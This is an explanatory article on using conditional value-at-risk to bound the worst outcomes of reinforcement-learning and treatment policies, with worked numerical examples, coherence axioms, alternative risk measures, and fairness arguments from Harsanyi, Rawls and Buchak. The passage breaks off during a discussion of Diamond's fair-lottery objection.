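# Bounding the worst outcomes of learned policies with conditional value-at-risk

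## What it means to bound a policy's worst outcomes

Conditional value-at-risk (CVaR) is the average outcome within the worst fraction α of cases, such as the worst 5% when α = 0.05. Bank regulators use it to set the capital that banks must hold against trading losses, and machine learning researchers use it to choose and check policies. A policy is a rule that turns information about a situation or a person into an action. One policy might steer a taxi through a city, and another might pick a treatment from a patient's record.

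People usually judge a policy by its average result. An average weights each outcome only by its probability, so many good results can hide a rare disaster. Godbout and Durand (2025), in *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions*, give the example of planning the shortest path to an organ for surgery, where some short paths run dangerously close to an artery or a nerve. The average is also a poor guide for anyone who faces the risk only once. Keramati, Tamkin and colleagues (2019), in *Being Optimistic to Be Conservative*, point out that a patient has a given knee replaced once or perhaps twice. The patient may therefore care more about the range of results from a single operation than about the average over hundreds.

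### Policies, returns and outcome distributions

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning that learns policies for sequences of decisions, where each action affects later situations. Its standard mathematical model is the Markov decision process (MDP). An MDP consists of states (the situations that can arise), actions (the choices available in each state), transition probabilities (the chance of each next state, given the current state and action) and rewards (a number for each step). "Markov" means that the transition probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on earlier ones. For a taxi, the state could be its position, the action the next road to take, and the reward the negative of the number of minutes the road takes. The transition probabilities would account for traffic lights and pedestrians.

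The return is the total reward that a policy collects in one run. Many papers discount it, multiplying later rewards by a factor that shrinks with time. Without discounting, the taxi's return is minus the length of the journey. A single decision, such as a prescription, is a run with one step, and its return is the outcome.

The same policy can produce a different return each time it runs, because the transitions are random. The outcome distribution gives every possible return and its probability. The average return, VaR and CVaR all summarize this distribution, but they depend on different parts of it.

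### Value-at-risk and conditional value-at-risk

Suppose that two policies each have ten equally likely outcomes, and that higher is better:

- Policy A gives −60, 10, 10, 10, 10, 20, 20, 20, 30 and 30, with a mean of 10.
- Policy B gives 0, 4, 6, 8, 8, 8, 10, 10, 10 and 12, with a mean of 7.6.

Policy A has the better average outcome. Anyone worried about bad outcomes could instead look at the worst fifth of outcomes by setting the tail level α to 0.2.

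Value-at-risk (VaR) is the outcome at the edge of the worst fraction α, or more exactly, the smallest value z for which the probability of an outcome at or below z is at least α. Under policy A, the probability of −60 or less is 0.1 and the probability of 10 or less is 0.5, so the VaR at α = 0.2 is 10. Under policy B it is 4. Policy A therefore ranks higher by VaR, and it would still rank higher if the −60 were −6,000, because its VaR would still be 10.

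CVaR averages the outcomes in the tail. At α = 0.2, the tail contains the two worst of the ten outcomes, so policy A scores (−60 + 10)/2 = −25 and policy B scores (0 + 4)/2 = 2. Policy B therefore ranks higher under CVaR.

| Tail level α | VaR of A | VaR of B | CVaR of A | CVaR of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −60 | 0 | −60 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 10 | 4 | −25 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 10 | 8 | −4 | 5.2 |
| 1 | 30 | 12 | 10 | 7.6 |

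Policy A has the better VaR at every level above 0.1, but policy B has the better CVaR until α reaches 0.87, where policy A's good outcomes make up for its one disaster. At α = 1 the tail is the whole distribution, so CVaR is the mean.

The tail contains exactly a fraction α of the probability, even when several outcomes tie. For policy A at α = 0.2, it includes the −60 and only one of the four 10s. Averaging every outcome at or below the VaR would include all four and give −4, which is not the CVaR. The two calculations agree when outcomes vary continuously, and many papers define CVaR for that case as the average of outcomes at or below the VaR.

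CVaR does not limit the single worst outcome. Policy A has a CVaR of −25 at α = 0.2 and can still return −60. The gap can be far larger when the tail contains many cases. Among a thousand equally likely runs, the tail at α = 0.05 holds fifty, so if the worst run's return drops by 500, the CVaR falls by only 10. CVaR equals the worst outcome only in the limit as α approaches zero or, with finitely many outcomes, when α is no larger than the probability of the worst one, as in the first row of the table. A high CVaR does limit how often returns are low. VaR is never below CVaR when higher is better, so a policy with a CVaR of 2 at α = 0.2 returns less than 2 in at most a fifth of cases.

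Keramati and colleagues recommend their method for learning a policy with a high CVaR where some outcomes are "undesirable but not catastrophic". Their algorithm learns by trial and error and makes no special effort to avoid very poor outcomes while it learns.

CVaR comes from finance, where the convention is to measure losses and name the level from the other end. Rockafellar and Uryasev (1999), in *Optimization of Conditional Value-at-Risk*, defined it as the average loss beyond the VaR at levels such as 0.90, 0.95 and 0.99, which correspond to α = 0.10, 0.05 and 0.01. They gave a practical method for choosing the portfolio that minimises it, and noted that the method would also work outside finance. *Conditional value-at-risk for general loss distributions* extended the theory to sets of separate outcomes, such as scenarios and finite samples. VaR was the popular measure in 1999, and regulators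 replaced it much later. The Basel Committee (2016), which sets international standards for banks, replaced VaR in its market-risk rules with expected shortfall, another name for CVaR, to capture "tail risk". Its *Internal models approach* requires banks that use their own models to compute expected shortfall daily at the 97.5th percentile (α = 0.025), but keeps VaR for the risk that a borrower defaults. In the United States, the Federal Reserve (2026) proposed the same replacement in March, and on 1 December it was preparing to finalise its Basel rules, according to EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Nears Basel III Proposal and GSIB Surcharge Framework*. Research on sequential decisions adopted CVaR before regulators did. *Risk-sensitive Actor-Critic with Static Spectral Risk Measures* (2025) cites work by Bäuerle and Ott from 2011 and by Chow and colleagues from 2015.

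### Luck, people and unknown worlds

The ten outcomes in the example could differ because of chance within a run, differences between people, or uncertainty about how the world works. The CVaR formula gives the same number in each case, but what that number means depends on why the outcomes differ.

Aleatoric uncertainty is the chance within a run that remains even when every probability is known. *Risk-Averse Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning* (Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes, 2021) gives the example of an automated taxi service. However long the taxi has been driving, it cannot predict with certainty whether the next light will be red.

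Differences between people produce a tail of bad outcomes when a policy suits some of them badly. Suppose policy A is a treatment rule for ten patients. All ten might face the same lottery, each with a one-in-ten chance of the −60 and an expected outcome of 10. Or nine might always do well while the same patient gets −60 every time. Pooled over many occasions, the patients' outcomes have the same distribution in both cases, and the same CVaR of −25. But in the second case one patient bears all the harm, instead of everyone sharing the risk equally. Whether that difference should count is partly a question of fairness, and pooled outcomes cannot settle it because they do not record which patient got which outcome.

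Epistemic uncertainty is ignorance about how the world works that data could reduce. In an example from Rigter and colleagues, a taxi starts a new day without knowing which roads are busy, and learns this as it drives. The direct route through the centre has the shortest expected time, but occasionally heavy traffic and a bad run of lights coincide there and make the journey extremely long. These long journeys result from the combination of uncertainty about traffic and randomness in the lights.

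Some methods account only for epistemic uncertainty. *Epistemic Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (2019) defines a CVaR over possible worlds, each an MDP that might be the true one. It first averages the returns within each world and then takes the tail of those averages. This order makes a large difference. Suppose that policy A's ten outcomes come from two equally likely worlds, one giving −60, 20, 20, 30 and 30 and the other giving 10, 10, 10, 10 and 20. The averages in the two worlds are 8 and 12. At α = 0.2, the CVaR over worlds is 8, while the CVaR of the return itself is −25. The −60 is bad luck within a world that is decent on average, so averaging within each world hides it.

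Rigter and colleagues instead take the CVaR of the total return, which reflects both kinds of uncertainty. They prove that this equals the average return against an imaginary adversary who can make bad worlds more likely and bad luck within them more likely, so a policy has to cope with both to do well. The factors by which the adversary raises the two probabilities can't multiply to more than 1/α. At α = 0.05 the limit is 20, so the adversary could make a day of heavy traffic four times as likely and a string of red lights on that day five times as likely.

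Which risk to bound also depends on the stage of development. For a robot still learning to drive at speed, *RACER* (2024) argues for particular caution about missing data and models that have not yet converged, since crashes need costly intervention and can damage the robot. More driving reduces that kind of risk, but not the risk from a patch of ice that appears at random.

### Trained, estimated and bounded tails

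A developer who reports that a policy handles its worst cases well may be making any of three claims of very different strength: that they trained the policy to have a good tail, that they estimated from test runs that the tail is good, or that they used test runs to calculate a limit on the tail with stated confidence.

A policy trained to maximize CVaR can fall short of the best achievable CVaR for several reasons. One is that the algorithm may search only among simple policies. The best action for CVaR can depend on the reward collected so far, but Keramati and colleagues search only for policies that don't depend on it. This generally reduces performance somewhat, though the policies in their experiments still reached a high CVaR. The algorithm may also report the wrong CVaR for the policy it finds. Chow and colleagues proposed a well-known method in 2015 that returns a policy together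 with a value for its CVaR. In 2023 Hau and colleagues found an MDP in which this method picks a suboptimal policy. Godbout and Durand proved that the reported value is never below the policy's true CVaR and can be above it. Any error in that value therefore makes the policy look safer than it is.

Estimating the tail means running the finished policy, or using records of its past runs, and averaging the worst fraction α of the outcomes. The estimate no longer depends on the training algorithm's own figures, but it does depend on the sample containing the disasters. If a tester runs policy A ten times, the chance that −60 never comes up is 0.9 to the tenth power, or about 35%. In that case, every observed outcome and the estimated CVaR at α = 0.2 are at least 10, so policy A looks safer than policy B. Rarer disasters take more runs to detect. If a disaster happens once in a thousand runs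 on average, a thousand test runs will still miss it about 37% of the time.

A bound on the tail has to allow for what the sample may have missed. The procedure for computing a 95% lower confidence bound on CVaR gives a number no higher than the true CVaR for at least 95% of the samples that could have been drawn. One such procedure uses the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality, which limits how far the true distribution is likely to lie from the sampled one. Keramati and colleagues use the inequality to make optimistic estimates. They shift probability from the bad outcomes to the best possible one, so that their algorithm will try actions for which it has little data. A safety claim needs the opposite shift, towards the worst possible outcome.

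The two percentages in the resulting statement are easy to confuse. In "With 95% confidence, the average over the worst 5% of runs is at least −30", the 5% specifies which runs are averaged, and the 95% describes how reliable the calculation is. If the bound is correct, it also implies that 95% of runs will stay above −30, because VaR is at least as high as CVaR, but individual runs can still fall far below −30. The 95% confidence accounts only for chance in the sample, so it no longer applies if the policy later encounters patients or roads unlike those in the test.

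## Choosing a tail measure and its level

CVaR is one of many ways to reduce an outcome distribution to a single cautious score. Researchers in finance narrowed the choices by listing properties that a reasonable measure should have.

### The coherence axioms

Artzner, Delbaen and colleagues (1999), in *Coherent Measures of Risk*, proposed four such properties and called a measure coherent if it has all of them. They measured risk, so a higher number was worse. With the sign changed, the axioms apply to a score S for a random outcome X, where higher is better:

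- Monotonicity: if X is at least as good as Y in every case, then S(X) ≥ S(Y).
- Translation invariance: S(X + a) = S(X) + a for any fixed amount a. A guaranteed bonus of 5 raises the score by 5.
- Positive homogeneity: S(hX) = hS(X) for any h > 0. Counting in cents instead of euros multiplies every score by 100 and leaves the ranking of policies unchanged.
- Superadditivity: S(X + Y) ≥ S(X) + S(Y). Two risks together score at least as well as their separate scores added up, because good luck in one can offset bad luck in the other. For a risk measure the inequality points the other way, and the usual name is subadditivity.

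VaR satisfies the first three axioms but not superadditivity. Suppose a company runs two delivery robots. Each day, each robot independently has a 4% chance of a crash that costs 100, and otherwise costs nothing. At α = 0.05 each robot has a VaR of 0, because its chance of crashing is below 5%. But the chance of at least one crash is 1 − 0.96², or 7.84%, so the VaR of the two together is −100.

The CVaR of one robot averages over the 4% of days with a crash and another 1% without, which gives (0.04 × −100 + 0.01 × 0)/0.05 = −80. For both robots together, the total is −200 with probability 0.0016 and −100 in the remaining 0.0484 of the tail. Their joint CVaR is therefore −103.2, which is higher than −160, the sum of their separate CVaRs.

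| Measure at α = 0.05 | One robot | Separate scores added | Both robots together |
|---|---|---|---|
| VaR | 0 | 0 | −100 |
| Average of all outcomes at or below the VaR | −4 | −8 | −102.0 |
| CVaR | −80 | −160 | −103.2 |

The shortcut in the middle row, which agrees with CVaR only when outcomes vary continuously, fails superadditivity here as badly as VaR does. *On the coherence of Expected Shortfall* (Acerbi and Tasche, 2002) gives a similar counterexample with two risky bonds that never default together. It also proves that CVaR is coherent whether outcomes are continuous or discrete.

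Superadditivity matters to anyone who checks the parts of a system separately. A team that tests each robot by VaR would approve both, even though the fleet loses 100 or more on one day in thirteen. With CVaR, the sum of the robots' separate scores is a lower bound on the fleet's CVaR, however their failures are related. The fleet's CVaR equals this bound if both robots run the same faulty software and always crash on the same days. The fleet's outcome is then 2X, so its CVaR is −160 by positive homogeneity. As the number of independent robots grows, the fleet's CVaR per robot approaches the mean of −4.

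Positive homogeneity is the most debatable axiom. If the company has only 150 in reserve, losing 200 is more than twice as bad as losing 100, but no coherent measure of the money lost can reflect that. The developer can include the cost of bankruptcy in the reward, or choose from the wider class of convex risk measures, which need not satisfy this axiom.

### Two formulas for CVaR

The definition of CVaR is awkward to optimize, because the tail depends on the α-quantile and the quantile moves whenever the policy changes. Rockafellar and Uryasev replaced the definition with a maximization over a single number b:

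CVaR_α(X) = max over b of { b − (1/α) E[(b − X)+] }

Here (b − X)+ is the shortfall below b, which is b − X when X is below b and zero otherwise.

To derive the formula, first set b equal to the VaR. The tail then consists of every outcome below b, plus enough of the probability at b to bring the total to α. Each outcome in the tail equals b minus its shortfall, which is zero for outcomes at b. The average over the tail is therefore b − (1/α) E[(b − X)+], so the expression in braces equals the CVaR when b is the VaR.

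No other b gives a larger value. Raising b by a small amount adds that amount to the first term, and adds that amount times P(X ≤ b), the probability of an outcome at or below b, to the expected shortfall. The slope of the expression is therefore 1 − P(X ≤ b)/α, which is positive while P(X ≤ b) is below α and negative once it is above α. So the expression rises until b reaches the VaR and never rises after that.

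For the ten-outcome policies at α = 0.2, it takes these values:

| b | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −30 | 0 |
| 4 | −28 | 2 |
| 6 | −27 | 2 |
| 10 | −25 | −3 |
| 20 | −40 | −42 |

The maxima are the CVaRs, −25 for policy A and 2 for policy B. For policy A at b = 10, only the −60 outcome falls below b, by 70. The mean shortfall over all outcomes is 7, so the value is 10 − 7/0.2 = −25. Policy B reaches its maximum at every b from 4 to 6, because exactly a fifth of its outcomes are at or below 4 and none lie between 4 and 6.

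This lets a developer search for the policy and b at the same time. The search yields a policy with maximal CVaR, and the best b is that policy's VaR. For a portfolio judged on a finite list of scenarios, the problem reduces to linear programming, which computers solve efficiently even at large scale. The problem becomes linear in the amounts invested when each scenario is given a new variable for its shortfall, constrained to be at least zero and at least b minus the portfolio's return.

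The dual formula describes the same number as a worst-case mean:

CVaR_α(X) = min over w of E[wX], where 0 ≤ w ≤ 1/α and E[w] = 1

Each w reweights the outcomes by multiplying each one's probability by at most 1/α, and the new probabilities must still add up to 1. The mean is lowest when the worst outcomes get the full weight of 1/α. Since α × 1/α = 1, the worst fraction α of the outcomes then has all the probability, so the lowest mean is the average of that fraction. At α = 0.2 the largest weight is 5, which can raise the probability of a single outcome from 0.1 to 0.5. Policy A's lowest mean is therefore 0.5 × −60 + 0.5 × 10 = −25, and policy B's is 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 4 = 2.

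In the two formulas, every choice of b gives a lower bound on the CVaR, and every permitted reweighting w gives an upper bound. This holds because E[wX] = b − E[w(b − X)] ≥ b − (1/α) E[(b − X)+] for any b and any permitted w, since w never exceeds 1/α. Even with the poor guess b = 0, the lower bound on policy A's CVaR is −30.

The dual formula also explains why CVaR is superadditive. The CVaR of a sum of two risks uses one reweighting for both. Choosing the worst reweighting for each risk separately can only lower the total or leave it unchanged. Artzner and colleagues showed that coherent measures in general are worst-case means of this kind and differ only in which reweightings they permit. CVaR permits reweightings that multiply any probability by at most 1/α, which gives a CVaR bound some protection when conditions in use differ from those in the test.

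### Alternatives to CVaR

A third policy, C, helps distinguish the measures. It has the same outcomes as policy A, except that the two worst are −25 and −25 instead of −60 and 10, so it has the same mean and the same CVaR at α = 0.2.

| Measure | Formula | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | E[X] | 10 | 7.6 | 10 |
| Variance | E[(X − E[X])²] | 600 | 11.0 | 355 |
| CVaR, α = 0.2 | max over b of b − (1/α) E[(b − X)+] | −25 | 2 | −25 |
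| Strict worst case | min X | −60 | 0 | −25 |
| Entropic risk, β = 0.01 | −(1/β) ln E[exp(−βX)] | 6.4 | 7.5 | 8.1 |
| Entropic value-at-risk, α = 0.2 | max over β of −(1/β) ln(E[exp(−βX)]/α) | −49.7 | 0.9 | −25 |
| Worse of two runs | E[min(X, X′)] | −0.4 | 5.8 | 0.3 |

Variance measures spread around the mean and ignores its direction. If policy A's outcomes were mirrored around 10, the −60 would become an 80 and the worst outcome would be −10, but the variance would still be 600. Variance also does not measure the level of the outcomes, so developers usually subtract some multiple of it from the mean. The resulting score is not monotone, which means an option that never does worse than another can still score lower. For example, a free lottery ticket with a one-in-ten chance of winning 100 has a mean of 10 and a variance of 900. If the score is the mean minus a tenth of the variance, the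 ticket scores −80 and having no ticket scores 0.

Luo, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Measures of Variability for Risk-averse Policy Gradient*, trained reinforcement learning policies with penalties on nine measures of spread. Variance-based penalties made policy updates unstable. Penalties on CVaR deviation and Gini deviation consistently produced cautious policies with high returns across tasks. CVaR deviation is the mean minus the CVaR, and Gini deviation is half the average gap between two independent runs. The mean minus the Gini deviation therefore equals the expected result of the worse of two runs (the last row of the table).

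The strict worst case ignores probability, so a disaster with a one-in-a-billion chance counts as much as one that happens one time in ten. If almost any policy could end in the same disaster, nearly all policies tie. For an outcome that follows a bell curve, the worst case is minus infinity.

Entropic risk uses every outcome but weights bad ones exponentially more. It approaches the mean as β approaches zero and the worst case as β grows. It distinguishes policies A and C, which CVaR at α = 0.2 does not. But it lacks positive homogeneity, so the meaning of β depends on the units of the reward. At β = 0.01, policy B scores higher than policy A. If the same rewards are recorded in units of ten and β stays at 0.01, policy A scores higher.

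Entropic value-at-risk (EVaR), which Amir Ahmadi-Javid introduced in 2011, removes the dependence on units by optimizing over β for a given α. It is coherent and never higher than CVaR at the same level. Its dual formula limits the total reweighting, measured by relative entropy (a standard measure of how far one distribution departs from another), but puts no separate limit on each outcome. For policy A, EVaR puts about 86% of the probability on the −60, where CVaR permits only 50%. However, EVaR is minus infinity when the bad tail thins out more slowly than exponentially, as it does for losses from some kinds of disaster.

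Pinelis (2013), in *An optimal three-way stable and monotonic spectrum of bounds on quantiles*, placed VaR, CVaR and EVaR in a single family indexed by k. VaR has k = 0, CVaR has k = 1, and EVaR is the limit as k goes to infinity. The measures are coherent for k ≥ 1. Between CVaR and EVaR, the variational formula is the same as for CVaR, except that the shortfall term becomes (E[((b − X)+)^k]/α)^(1/k). A higher k gives large shortfalls more weight. At k = 2 and α = 0.2, policy A scores about −38 and policy C still scores −25.

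Spectral measures, which economists call rank-dependent, weight each outcome by its rank. The score is the integral of φ(p)q(p) over p from 0 to 1, where q(p) is the p-quantile of the outcome and φ(p) is the weight at that rank. CVaR is the case where φ equals 1/α up to rank α and zero above it. The mean has φ = 1 everywhere. The expected value of the worse of two independent runs has φ(p) = 2(1 − p), which falls steadily from the worst outcome to the best.

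Acerbi (2001), in *Risk Aversion and Coherent Risk Measures*, proved that a spectral score is coherent exactly when the weights are never negative, never increase towards better outcomes and integrate to 1. His own summary was that a coherent measure "assigns bigger weights to worse cases". VaR breaks this rule in the most extreme way, because it puts all its weight on rank α and none on anything worse. (Acerbi's paper calls CVaR expected shortfall and uses the name "conditional value-at-risk" for the incoherent shortcut.)

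*Quantifying the degree of risk aversion of spectral risk measures* (2024) describes each of the other spectral measures as a fixed mixture of CVaRs at different levels. It relates spectral measures to Yaari's dual theory of choice, in which a cautious person distorts the probabilities of outcomes, whereas expected utility theory distorts their values. Kusuoka showed more generally that every coherent measure that depends only on the outcome distribution is the worst case over a set of such mixtures. A developer who finds CVaR too crude can therefore usually combine several levels instead of abandoning it.

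### What CVaR leaves out

CVaR doesn't depend on outcomes above the α-quantile. If policy A's three 20s and two 30s all rose by 100, its mean would go from 10 to 60, but its CVaR at α = 0.2 would stay at −25. A training algorithm that maximizes CVaR alone would not favor the improved policy. Acerbi recommended giving every rank a weight above zero for anyone who wants to distinguish such cases.

The simplest way to do this is to mix CVaR with the mean, as in (1 − λ) × CVaR + λ × mean, with λ between 0 and 1. The mixture is coherent, and every improvement in a good outcome raises the score a little. At α = 0.2, policy A scores higher than policy B only when λ exceeds about 0.92.

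Subtracting a multiple c of the CVaR deviation from the mean gives the same mixture with λ = 1 − c, but only while c is at most 1. Raising c to 2 to penalize risk more strongly makes the score twice the CVaR minus the mean. Good outcomes then have negative weight, so a policy can score higher by making them worse. For example, raising policy A's two 30s to 130 would lower its score from −60 to −80.

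Another option is to maximize the mean subject to a floor on CVaR. If the floor is 0 at α = 0.2, only policy B qualifies. If it is −30, all three policies qualify, and A and C tie for the highest mean. This approach suits an organization with a definite safety requirement, but once a policy meets the floor, further improvement in the tail counts only if it raises the mean.

Andrieu, De Lara and Seck (2009), in *Conditional Value-at-Risk Constraint and Loss Aversion Utility Functions*, worked out what such a floor implies about preferences. The decision-maker acts as though each unit above a reference point counts as a gain of one, and each unit below it counts as a loss of θ = 1 + λ/α. Here λ is the amount of average outcome given up for each unit by which the floor rises. At the best decision, the reference point is the VaR.

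CVaR also ignores how outcomes are spread within the tail, which is why it gives policies A and C the same score. Mixing CVaR with the mean does not separate them, because their means are also equal. Lowering α to 0.1 does, giving policy A a CVaR of −60 and policy C a CVaR of −25. To account for the wider tail as well, a developer can average the CVaRs at both levels, which gives −42.5 for A and −25 for C. EVaR and Pinelis's measures with k above 1 also separate the two policies. If one outcome is unacceptable regardless of what is gained in exchange, an explicit limit on its probability expresses that more directly than any average.

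### Choosing α

People mostly choose α by convention. Andrieu and colleagues give 0.05 and 0.01 as typical, and banking rules use 0.025. There is no mathematical reason to prefer any of these values. Acerbi found no natural choice on financial grounds and treated the weights as expressing the investor's own attitude to risk.

The conventional levels can imply a great deal of caution. In an example from Andrieu and colleagues, an investor divides money between a safe asset worth €1,030 at the end and a stock index with a mean final value of €1,144 and a standard deviation of €249. Under a CVaR constraint, the investor's implied loss-aversion coefficient θ is 6.6 at α = 0.05 and 22 at α = 0.01. In Kahneman and Tversky's experiments on how people weigh losses against gains, the median coefficient was 2.25. The exact values of θ depend on the two assets, but a developer who copies a level from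 banking may be adopting a much stronger aversion to losses than the people affected have.

The main argument for a small α is that a large one hides rare disasters by averaging them with ordinary outcomes. Suppose a policy returns −1,000 once in a thousand runs and 10 otherwise. Its CVaR is −10.2 at α = 0.05, −91 at α = 0.01 and −1,000 at α = 0.001. At α = 0.05, the policy has the same CVaR as one that always returns −10.2, which would be misleading if −1,000 stands for a death. So α should not be much larger than the probability of the event the developer most wants to avoid. A small α also suits harm that is irreversible, or that falls on someone who faces the risk only once.

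A larger α makes better use of data. At α = 0.001, the tail of a thousand test runs is a single outcome, so the estimate is very unreliable. In a simulator, a very small α can also make the result depend on the part of the model that its builders know least about, since they have seen few real disasters. Caution also lowers average performance. Choosing policy B over policy A reduces the average by 2.4 units per run. Where one organization bears the total of many independent runs, good and bad luck largely cancel out, and a larger α is easier to justify. That argument fails if the runs share a cause of failure or if each run affects a different person. In the second case, α may partly express how small a minority the policy should protect.

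Several levels are usually defensible, so it helps to compute the scores over a range. Policy B has a higher CVaR than policy A at every level below 0.87, so people who disagree over whether to use 0.01 or 0.2 would still make the same choice between them. Between policies A and C, the level matters only below 0.2, where C is better. Comparing policies across levels is easier with CVaR than with VaR because CVaR changes continuously with α, as Acerbi and Tasche proved. Policy A's VaR jumps from −60 to 10 as α passes 0.1, while its CVaR rises gradually, to about −54 at α = 0.11 and −25 at α = 0.2.

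## Deciding whether the worst cases are unlucky runs or badly-off people

When each outcome in a distribution belongs to a different person, CVaR is the average welfare of the worst-off fraction α of the population. Whether it measures fairness depends on whether those people had poor prospects or just bad luck.

### CVaR as a measure of social welfare

*Taking Risks behind the Veil of Ignorance* (Buchak, 2017) compares two social policies. Under policy X, 20% of people scrape by in unpleasant jobs (welfare 1), 50% have enough money but work long, boring hours (welfare 4), 29% are wealthy and fairly fulfilled (welfare 6), and 1% are very wealthy and fulfilled (welfare 7). Under policy Y, everyone has a welfare of 4.

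| α | Generalized Lorenz curve of X | CVaR of X | CVaR of Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 1 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 1.4 | 2.8 | 4 |
| 0.9 | 3.4 | 3.78 | 4 |
| 1 | 4.01 | 4.01 | 4 |

The generalized Lorenz curve, a standard tool for comparing inequality, gives the total welfare of the worst-off fraction α, divided by the size of the whole population. Dividing this by α gives that group's average welfare, which is the CVaR. At α = 1 the CVaR is the mean, which utilitarians maximize, and as α approaches zero it approaches the welfare of the very worst off. Policy X has the higher mean, but policy Y has the higher CVaR for α below about 0.997, so only someone who gives the richest people almost as much weight as the poorest would choose policy X.

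In *Policy Learning with α-Expected Welfare*, Fan, Qi and Xu (2025) propose choosing treatments, training programmes and financial aid by this measure. Their example is a diabetes drug that helps the low-risk majority of patients but harms some high-risk patients. If the prescribing rule has to be simple, the rule with the best average may give the drug to nearly everyone. A rule chosen for the worst-off tenth would avoid that. But different policies can leave different people in the worst-off tenth, so a higher CVaR does not mean that everyone who was badly off before has gained.

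Economists often require a welfare measure to satisfy the Pigou–Dalton principle, under which a distribution improves when welfare moves from a better-off person to a worse-off one without changing their order. Fan and colleagues point out that CVaR increases only if such a transfer moves welfare from someone above rank α to someone below it. At α = 0.5, the tail of policy X contains people with welfare 1 and people with welfare 4, and moving a little welfare from the latter to the former leaves the CVaR at 2.8. The standard Gini social welfare function increases with every such transfer. It equals the expected welfare of the worse-off of two people picked at random, which is about 3.1 under policy X.

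The survey *Fairness in Reinforcement Learning* (Reuel and Ma, 2024) describes a more general form that some reinforcement learning researchers use. It sorts n people from worst off to best off and takes a weighted sum of their welfare. Putting all the weight on the worst-off person gives the maximin rule. Putting equal weights on the k worst-off people and none on the rest gives CVaR at α = k/n.

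### Pooled outcomes and person-level expectations

All of this assumes that each person has one known level of welfare. A policy that acts repeatedly on the same people gives each of them a distribution of outcomes, and the result then depends on whether the analyst combines each person's possible outcomes first or combines across people first.

Suppose ten people live under one of two policies. Under the shared-risk policy, each loses 10 on one day in ten, at random. Under the fixed-victim policy, the same person loses 10 every day and the other nine lose nothing.

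| Measure at α = 0.1 | Shared risk | Fixed victim |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | −1 | −1 |
| CVaR of pooled outcomes | −10 | −10 |
| CVaR over person-level expectations | −1 | −10 |
| Average of each person's own CVaR | −10 | −1 |
| CVaR across people of each person's own CVaR | −10 | −10 |

Pooling combines every person's days into one distribution. Under both policies, a tenth of those person-days have a loss of 10, so the pooled CVaR is −10. Taking expectations first averages out each person's luck. Everyone's expected outcome is then −1 under the shared-risk policy, while the victim's is −10 under the fixed-victim policy. Only this measure ranks the fixed-victim policy as worse. Averaging each person's own CVaR ranks the shared-risk policy as worse, because it penalizes bad days but not their concentration on one person.

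The pooled CVaR is never higher than the CVaR over person-level expectations at the same α. This follows from the dual formula, because any reweighting of whole people can also be done by reweighting individual days. The pooled CVaR is therefore a lower bound on the average expectation of the worst-off fraction α of people, but a low value doesn't show whether anyone is badly off in the long run.

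Person-level expectations make most sense when gains and losses add up over a life. After a year under the shared-risk policy, each person has lost about 365, while the fixed victim has lost 3,650. A death on the operating table can't average out over a person's life, so a one-in-ten risk of it for everyone is a disaster even though everyone shares it equally. The person-level tail then measures whether people's chances are equal and the pooled tail measures how bad the results are, so a developer who cares about both needs both numbers.

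Estimating the person-level tail also requires more information. A single day's records from a large population would look the same under both policies, with a tenth of people losing 10. To tell the policies apart, an analyst needs repeated observations of the same people, or recorded characteristics that predict who will do badly. Fan and colleagues observe one outcome per person, so their worst-off tenth includes people who were just unlucky. An analyst could average over patients with the same age and diagnosis, but that treats every unrecorded difference between them as luck.

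### Choosing from behind a veil of ignorance

The same formula applies to unlucky runs and to badly-off people, but that doesn't show that the same caution is right for both. The best-known arguments for a connection are based on what someone would choose for a society if they didn't know which person in it they would be.

The economist John Harsanyi gave the first influential version in the 1950s. He described a chooser with "an equal probability of being put in the place of any individual" (quoted in the online essay *Harsanyi's simple “proof” of utilitarianism*). Harsanyi held that a rational chooser maximizes expected utility. With equal probabilities, expected utility is the population's average utility, so the chooser takes policy X, which averages 4.01 against 4 for the alternative. By this argument, α should be 1 for both people and luck.

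John Rawls, a political philosopher, used a similar device in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) and reached nearly the opposite conclusion. His choosers cannot assign probabilities to the positions they might occupy. They care little about gains above the minimum they can guarantee themselves, and the alternatives could leave them with far less than that minimum. Rawls argued that under those conditions they would compare policies by their worst positions and choose policy Y. The result is his difference principle, which applies after everyone has basic liberties and allows the better off further advantages only if these also benefit the worst off.

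CVaR with a small α comes close to the difference principle, as Fan and colleagues note, though Rawls's choosers would have no probabilities to compute it with. Rawls was also concerned with what people in each social position can expect over a lifetime, which corresponds to a tail of person-level expectations. A run of bad days spread evenly over the population would not make any group the worst off in his sense.

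Buchak's position lies between these two. She argues first that a rational person may give bad outcomes more than their share of weight. Policy X gives everyone 1, the top 80% another 3, the top 30% another 2, and the top 1% another 1. An average weights each benefit by the share of people who receive it. A cautious chooser might use the square of that share, which values policy X at 1 + 0.64 × 3 + 0.09 × 2 + 0.0001 × 1, or about 3.1, and would then prefer policy Y.

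People differ in how cautious they are, so Buchak needs a reason to choose one attitude to risk for everyone behind the veil. She considers an acquaintance with a sore shoulder, which is equally likely to be a muscle spasm or a pulled muscle. Heat would relieve a spasm but make a pulled muscle intensely painful, while ice is safe but helps less. A person could reasonably choose either for themselves, but should choose ice for an acquaintance whose attitude to risk they don't know. Buchak generalizes this into the rule that when we don't know the risk attitudes of the people we are choosing for, we should assume the most cautious reasonable one. Behind the veil, this rule gives more weight to people who are worse off.

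Buchak's argument supports a cautious measure over people, but CVaR alone goes further than she does. She wants everyone's interests to count for something. She writes that the better off can easily accept losing 10 so that the worse off gain 20, but may not accept losing 2,000 so that the worse off gain 10. CVaR at α = 0.1 favors the second exchange whenever the person who loses 2,000 stays out of the worst-off tenth. A mixture of CVaR and the mean fits her view better.

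Buchak assumes without argument that a person behind the veil of ignorance has an equal chance of being anyone. Weithman (2025), in *Avoiding risks behind the veil of ignorance*, argues that both this assumption and Buchak's hypothesis about attitudes to risk are untenable. Without equal chances, the weight of a social position need not depend on the number of people in it, and the veil no longer leads to a formula like CVaR.

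### Fair lotteries

The economist Peter Diamond raised a different difficulty for Harsanyi in 1967. Suppose that only one of two people can receive a benefit, and society is indifferent about which of them gets it. Expected utility theory then requires society to be indifferent between giving it to the first person outright and tossing a coin for it. Diamond preferred the coin toss because it gives both people a fair chance.

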